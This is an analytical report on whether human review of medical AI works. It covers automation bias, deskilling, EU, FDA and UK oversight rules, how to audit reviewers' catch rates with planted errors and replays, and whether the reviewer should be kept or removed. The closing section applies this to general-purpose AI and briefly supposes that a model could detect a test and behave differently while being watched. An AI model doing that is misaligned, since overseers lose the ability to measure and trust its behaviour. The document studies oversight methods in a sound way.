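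Less effort seems the more likely explanation in the Polish study. The endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and after AI was introduced they still worked without it in nearly half of the examinations. They are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Researchers could test this by showing endoscopists recorded videos before and after a period with AI and telling them it was a test. If they did as well as before on the videos but worse in the clinic, effort would be the problem.

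Lehman's data provide indirect evidence about whether radiologists lost skill by using CAD. The 107 radiologists who read both with and without CAD used it for a median of 93% of their examinations. Without it, they found 89.6% of cancers, compared with 87.3% for all readings without CAD, so heavy users did not seem to have become poor unaided readers. This is weak reassurance about current AI, because some of the unaided readings may date from before a radiologist started using CAD, and because CAD was wrong so often that radiologists could never rely on it alone.

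The evidence on effort in radiology is about how readers work while the AI is on. In the NHS eye-tracking experiment, for example, readers always did the unaided session first, so the experiment could not show whether they kept searching less after the software was removed.

In pathology, one Articulate Pro specialist noticed a suspicious area but held off ordering a special stain because an AI check was coming. The specialist had not lost any skill, but if the AI had not flagged the area, or had been out of service that day, a cancer might have been missed.

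In the Utrecht lymph-node trial, any loss of effort would have been harder to detect, because pathologists usually started each two-week period without AI right after two weeks with it. If they were less careful in the unaided weeks than they had been before the trial, the comparison would make the AI look more useful than it was. Trials that alternate in this way could check for the problem by measuring unaided performance for a few months before introducing the AI.

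### Trainees who never acquire the skill

Before-and-after studies like the Polish one cannot detect any harm to trainees who learn with AI from the start, because those trainees have no earlier performance to decline from. All 19 endoscopists in that study had learned endoscopy without AI. To measure the effect on trainees, researchers would have to train similar groups with and without AI and then test both unaided.

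In the breast-imaging experiments, wrong AI advice misled less experienced radiologists and residents more easily than their seniors. If doctors learn to recognise wrong suggestions through experience, a training programme that replaces some of that experience with AI could produce specialists who are worse at recognising them. The experiments did not test this, because they compared people at different stages of careers that began largely without AI and did not follow anyone who learned with it.

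AI could also change what trainees see. When software clears low-risk mammograms by itself, trainees may read fewer normal ones, and they need to know the range of normal to recognise an abnormal one. If AI leads a pathology department to order fewer special stains, as happened in Articulate Pro, trainees there could lose a source of feedback on their first impressions.

AI need not erode skill, because it can also be used to teach. Imaging Technology News' *Study Shows AI Tool Can Help Identify Training Gaps for Radiology Residents* (2026) describes a study in which AI tracked the conditions that radiology residents saw each day, so that their teachers could give them extra cases of the kinds they had missed. An AI that gives the correct diagnosis, confirmed by biopsy or follow-up, only after the trainee answers would offer practice that a busy department often cannot. Showing the AI's answer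 first may speed up the day's work but teach the trainee less.

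## What the evidence means for claims of human oversight

Companies, hospitals and governments often defend an AI system by pointing out that a qualified person reviews its output. This supports a claim of safety only if the reviewer corrects enough of the system's errors, and leaves enough of its correct answers alone, for the final decisions to be acceptable. A reviewer's qualifications do not show that the reviewer does either.

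### Where the rules rely on a reviewer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, which include most medical devices that use AI, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Makers must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias. The Act has no rule for medical AI like the one it sets for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it (with exceptions for policing and migration).

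Article 14 does not yet bind makers of medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed its application to these products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Stand-alone high-risk systems must comply from 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, though makers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. Under the same regulation, organisations must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

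Of the two main EU laws on AI medical devices, only the AI Act requires human oversight. *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that the Medical Device Regulation has no such rule. In December 2025 the Commission proposed taking most of these devices out of the AI Act's scope. The doctors' organisation CPME (2026) asked legislators to keep the oversight duty, and they did. The Commission can still limit particular AI Act requirements where product law gives equal protection, but it is hard to see how it could do so for oversight while the Medical Device Regulation has no oversight rule.

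In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device can depend partly on whether it is intended to allow human review. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives guidance on an exemption that Congress created in 2016. *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript from the consultancy Innolitics, lists the exemption's four conditions. One is that the software must be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify. Software for urgent decisions cannot qualify either, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check it. A program that suggests diagnoses from symptoms and laboratory results might qualify.

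The FDA guidance describes automation bias, including errors caused by a missing prompt, but a developer can meet the review condition mainly by giving users clear information about the software and the patient. Some developers may need to test usability, but the guidance does not call for measuring how many wrong recommendations professionals catch. The physicians in the Pakistani trial were trained in AI and free to question GPT-4o's suggestions, and the planted errors still misled them.

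The UK government's position concerns advanced general-purpose AI. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for international agreement that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The first of four guardrails in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. This is a goal, and the government does not claim that people can already do it. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems.

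### Green's argument and some replies

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt an algorithm that it could not otherwise defend by promising that an official will check each decision, and when the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would review its case before the algorithm was adopted.

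The medical evidence supports the first objection only in part. The pathologists in the laryngeal biopsy study and the dermatologists in the NHS skin clinic did catch errors, so the claim that people cannot oversee AI is too strong. But reviewers' success varies widely with the task, their experience and the kind of error, and nobody can assume it in advance.

A defender of the AI Act can also reply that high-risk systems must meet other requirements, and that Article 14 treats oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain after makers have met them. On that reading, having a human reviewer does not excuse a bad system. The strength of this reply depends on enforcement, and effective oversight is difficult to inspect. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives Article 14 as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests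 cannot easily address. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists, but would need an experiment to find out whether reviewers press it at the right time.

The duty concerning automation bias has a similar weakness. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on makers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A maker can easily add a warning to the manual, but the hospital controls the length of the queue. Sánchez points out that a reviewer can satisfy a "human in the loop" rule by countersigning recommendations without examining them.

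These replies weaken the claim that oversight fails more than they weaken Green's remedy. A hospital could adopt that remedy by asking for evidence about the reviewers as well as the software. The MASAI trial provided some of this evidence for one way of organising breast screening, because it tested the radiologists and the AI together.

### Two rates that average accuracy hides

Whether review works depends on the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer catches and the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Suppose an AI answers one yes-or-no question about each of 10,000 patients and gets 100 wrong. The table compares four hypothetical reviewers.

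| Reviewer | Errors caught (of 100) | Correct outputs overturned (of 9,900) | Outputs changed | Final accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99.0% |
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 99.1% |
| B | 80 | 70 | 150 | 99.1% |
| C | 60 | 160 | 220 | 98.0% |

A and B have the same accuracy, although A lets through 90 of the AI's errors and B lets through only 20. C makes the result less accurate than it would be with no review. C might still be worth having if the AI's errors are missed cancers and the errors C introduces are unnecessary follow-up scans.

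Hospitals can easily count how often reviewers change an output, but Sánchez warns against using this override rate alone to measure performance. A rate near zero may mean that reviewers accept everything, or that the AI is accurate and the cases are simple. A high rate may come from irritation with constant alerts. For the AI in the table, a perfect reviewer would change 1% of outputs, but so would a reviewer who changed 100 correct answers and caught no errors.

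### How many errors an audit needs

To measure a reviewer's catch rate, auditors need to know which outputs were wrong. If they check 1,000 cases from an AI that errs 1% of the time, they should expect to find about ten errors, though the number could easily range from four to 17 by chance. Suppose they find ten, and the reviewer caught five. The observed catch rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81%.

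A hospital with that result cannot tell whether its reviewer misses four errors in five or catches four in five. Even a perfect ten out of ten would be compatible with a true rate as low as 69%. Larger audits narrow the range slowly:

| Cases audited | Expected AI errors | Errors caught | 95% confidence interval for the catch rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 19% to 81% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 40% to 60% |
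| 40,000 | 400 | 200 | 45% to 55% |

These intervals assume that every error is equally easy to catch, and they pool the results of all reviewers. If five radiologists share the 1,000 cases, each will encounter about two errors, far too few to show who needs help.

The rate at which the reviewer overturns correct outputs is much easier to estimate. The same 1,000 cases contain about 990 correct outputs, and if the reviewer overturns ten of them, the interval runs from about 0.5% to just under 2%. A routine audit can therefore measure this rate fairly precisely, but it provides little evidence of how well the reviewer protects patients from incorrect outputs.

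Auditing the most serious errors would take even more cases. If screening software misses a cancer in 0.12% of examinations, the rate given earlier, auditors would need roughly 83,000 examinations to collect 100 misses. They would also have to wait for interval cancers to appear.

The AI errors that a reviewer accepts are all in cases where the reviewer agreed with the AI. Checking only the disagreements would save work, but it would find none of these errors, so the catch rate would be meaningless. At least a random sample of agreements needs an independent check, by biopsy, later follow-up or specialists who have not seen the AI's answer.

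### Planted errors and locked first opinions

To get more errors to study, a hospital could add old cases to reviewers' ordinary work, with the AI's original output attached. These would be cases in which the AI was wrong and the diagnosis is now certain. Adding 100 of them to 10,000 current cases would raise the AI's apparent error rate only from 1% to about 2%. If reviewers caught 50, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would run from about 40% to 60%, and the auditors would not have to establish the correct diagnosis in every current case.

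Evans and colleagues planted old mammograms in radiologists' normal work, which shows that something similar is feasible. They were not studying responses to AI, but the practical problems are the same. The hospital has to intercept each report on a planted case before anyone acts on it, and the old cases must look like new ones. Planting wrong advice about a current patient would be much harder to justify.

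Planted errors test staff only on the kinds of failure that somebody thought to plant. Obvious errors will inflate the catch rate, because real AI errors may cluster in cases that are also hard for people, as they did among the laryngeal biopsies. Planting archived failures of the same software avoids some of this problem, but they cannot represent a new fault introduced by the next update. Staff who know about the scheme may also become more careful. That would be good for patients, but the measured rate would then apply only while the scheme continues.

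Unlike the catch rate, first opinions locked before reviewers see the AI's answer show what they would have decided without it. Suppose reviewers see 100 cases in which the AI is wrong, and their locked opinions are right in 70. After seeing the AI's answers, they are right in 50, a catch rate of 50%. The locked opinions might show that reviewers abandoned 25 correct answers and found five new ones. Without those opinions, the 25 would look like cases that were simply too difficult.

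Reviewers who never knew the right answer need better training or a specialist's help, while those who knew it but gave it up after seeing the AI's advice may need to see that advice in a different way. But requiring reviewers to lock in an opinion before they see the AI's answer changes how they work. Many products show the AI's answer from the start, and people may put less effort into a first opinion if they expect help, as one pathologist in Articulate Pro did. Withholding the AI on a small random share of cases would help check for these effects.

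### Comparing the team with both alternatives

A hospital that already uses AI can observe only how its clinicians perform with the AI, not what they would have decided alone or what would have happened if it had accepted every AI output. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to compare all three. The method randomizes, case by case, whether the human sees the AI's recommendation. The human always makes the final decision, so the comparison doesn't require letting the AI act alone.

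The method also works when some decisions leave the outcome unknown. Suppose doctors learn whether a patient has cancer only if they order a biopsy, and 2,000 patients are randomly split evenly between doctors with AI and doctors without it. The doctors with AI find 60 cancers and the others find 50. Nobody knows how many cancers there were, but random assignment makes the expected number the same in both groups, so the doctors with AI missed an estimated ten fewer.

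The AI alone is harder to assess. If it would have biopsied 20 patients whom the doctors did not, nobody knows how many of them had cancer. The number could be anywhere from 0 to 20, so the comparison gives a range of possible results. That range may still be conclusive if the AI does worse even under the most favourable assumption, or better even under the least favourable one.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to an experiment in which a judge saw an algorithm's risk assessments for some people awaiting trial but not for others. The assessments did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge. In the six clinical settings that Khosravi and Huo reanalysed, by contrast, the AI alone usually did best.

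Khosravi and Huo propose a method that takes less work for a workflow that is already running. They replay selected cases, some with the human alone and some with the AI alone. They first run a small pilot in which every case is handled by the human alone, the AI alone, and both together, to learn how to predict the scores for replays that are not run. They then give each later case a separate probability for each kind of replay and randomly select which replays to run using those probabilities.

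Let *T* be the team's score on a case, *m* the predicted score of the AI alone, *Y* its actual score if someone replays the case, and *q* the probability of a replay. The estimated gain of the team over the AI is

*T* − *m* if there is no replay, and

*T* − *m* − (*Y* − *m*)/*q* if there is.

Suppose the team scores 0.90, the AI's predicted score is 0.80, its true score is 0.85, and the probability of a replay, *q*, is 0.2. The estimated gain is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 without a replay and 0.10 − 0.05/0.2 = −0.15 with one. The average is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × (−0.15) = 0.05, which is the true gain. Individual estimates can be far off, but a bad prediction does not bias the average.

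The method is more likely to run a replay when the missing score is hard to predict or when the replay informs the comparison that is closer to failing, and less likely when the replay is expensive. All else equal, a replay that costs four times as much is half as likely to be run. In simulations where one comparison was clearly harder to settle, the method correctly established in 77% of runs that the team beat both alternatives, compared with 65% for a standard method at the same cost. When the two comparisons were about equally hard, it did worse than the standard method (39% against 44%).

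In radiology, the AI-only replay takes almost no extra work because the software has already produced an answer. Most of the work is having a radiologist read the case without the software. That radiologist would know that no patient's care depended on the reading, so the replay brings back the laboratory effect. A colonoscopy cannot be fully replayed because a recording shows only where the first endoscopist pointed the camera.

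Both methods also leave a hospital to choose what to score. If it is most concerned about missed cancers, it should score them separately. The formula for deciding whether to keep the workflow includes a minimum gain over each alternative, and the hospital could set the minimum gain over the AI high enough to justify the clinicians' time.

### The case for removing the human

If an AI is more accurate alone than with a reviewer, review harms patients on average and takes clinicians away from other work. The six-setting reanalysis and the four studies in which diagnostic teams did worse than the AI both support this conclusion for the cases they tested. They were reader studies, so they do not show how an autonomous service would perform.

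Sánchez describes more direct evidence, a prospective trial of the autonomous system for diabetic retinal damage. Among 900 participants, the system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, which met targets set in advance with the FDA, and no specialist checked its results at the time. The task suits autonomy fairly well because it is narrow and a clinic can send people with positive results to an eye specialist. The trial shows that the system met a standard by itself. It does not show that a reviewer would have made the results worse, because it did not test the system with a specialist reviewing its output.

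Radiologists read every examination in both MASAI and PRAIM, so these studies provide less support for removing the human than their results might suggest. A programme cannot infer from the success of one radiologist working with AI that AI alone would do equally well.

### The case for keeping the human

One argument for keeping a reviewer is that the AI may encounter a kind of case its tests did not include. If such a case occurs once in 1,000 patients, a test set of 1,000 has about a 37% chance of containing none, so the AI could score very high and still fail every such case. Software can also perform worse at a new hospital, as the first Epic sepsis model did, or receive images it cannot analyse, as DERM did.

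The argument that human reviewers are needed for unfamiliar cases assumes that they will recognise those cases. The NHS readers found far fewer of the cancers their software missed than they had found when reading without it. A person who approves thousands of correct outputs may be badly prepared to catch an incorrect one, and if unaided skill declines with disuse, the reviewer may become less able to help over time. The relevant evidence is how often reviewers catch errors in unusual cases and new kinds of failure. Evaluators can estimate this by planting errors, at least for failures that someone has already seen.

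The sepsis model also shows a limit of case-by-case review. According to Sánchez, clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge from them how well a model performs across a population. Somebody has to collect the results and compare them with patient outcomes. Without that comparison, a hospital could have a doctor involved in every decision and still not notice that its software misses two-thirds of cases.

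Accountability is a separate reason for human oversight, and accuracy studies cannot refute it. Patients may want a person who can explain a decision, listen to an objection and answer for a mistake. Vicente and Matute note that EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, particularly decisions that significantly affect them. A clinician can also reject a recommendation that is accurate by the software's measure but wrong for the patient, such as aggressive treatment the patient does not want.

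These reasons do not always require someone to review every output. A service could let patients ask for a human decision, or have a doctor explain the result and take responsibility for what follows. Researchers could partly determine whether reviewers can really reject the AI's output by examining whether they have enough time and information, and whether those who override the AI suffer for it. A doctor who has 20 seconds per case and must justify each disagreement in writing has little opportunity to reject the output, even with the authority to do so.

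The two sides disagree much less when they consider particular groups of cases, as the deferral schemes in breast screening do. The hard part is proving that the AI can tell which cases it should decide alone, since nobody will check those cases for mistakes.

### Who is liable

Malpractice law usually compares a doctor's conduct with customary practice. Sánchez explains that AI makes this test less certain because its use is spreading unevenly. A doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. If courts punish one of these mistakes more than the other, reviewers have a reason to accept or reject AI outputs more often than the evidence warrants. This may change both the catch rate and the rate of wrongly overturned outputs.

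NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article by Daniel Sokol, cited by Sánchez. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, giving reasons other than that the AI made it. These notes would also help auditors interpret override rates. But making reviewers legally responsible does not make them effective, and Green's worry applies here too, because a signature can move blame from the maker or the hospital to the person least able to change the software.

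### Supervising general-purpose AI

The same arithmetic applies to any AI whose work people review. If errors are rare, a small audit will contain too few of them to estimate the catch rate well, and a reviewer who approves everything will still have high overall accuracy. Wider research on automation shows that people tend to accept wrong advice outside medicine too. But the specific figures do not transfer between fields, so we cannot use the rate at which radiologists catch cancers that their software missed to predict how many faults an engineer will find in a program written by AI.

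In medicine, a biopsy, a special stain or two years of follow-up can often reveal who was right, but much general-purpose work has no comparable check. Programming comes fairly close to medicine in this respect. Khosravi and Huo cite a financial technology company that is moving towards having its developers review an AI agent's changes to its code. Tests can reveal some faults, although a security hole may stay hidden for years. An organisation that seeks advice on business strategy or government policy sees the result of only the option it chose, and may never learn the right answer. Without that answer, auditors cannot count the AI's errors or calculate what share of them the reviewer caught.

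Planted errors can help test human reviewers when people know enough to construct them. A company could insert a known security flaw into an AI agent's code and see whether the reviewer finds it. This only covers mistakes that people can already recognise. If an AI's work goes beyond what its overseers understand, nobody may know how to plant the most important errors. A general-purpose model might also detect a test and behave differently during it, which software that only scores mammograms would not do.
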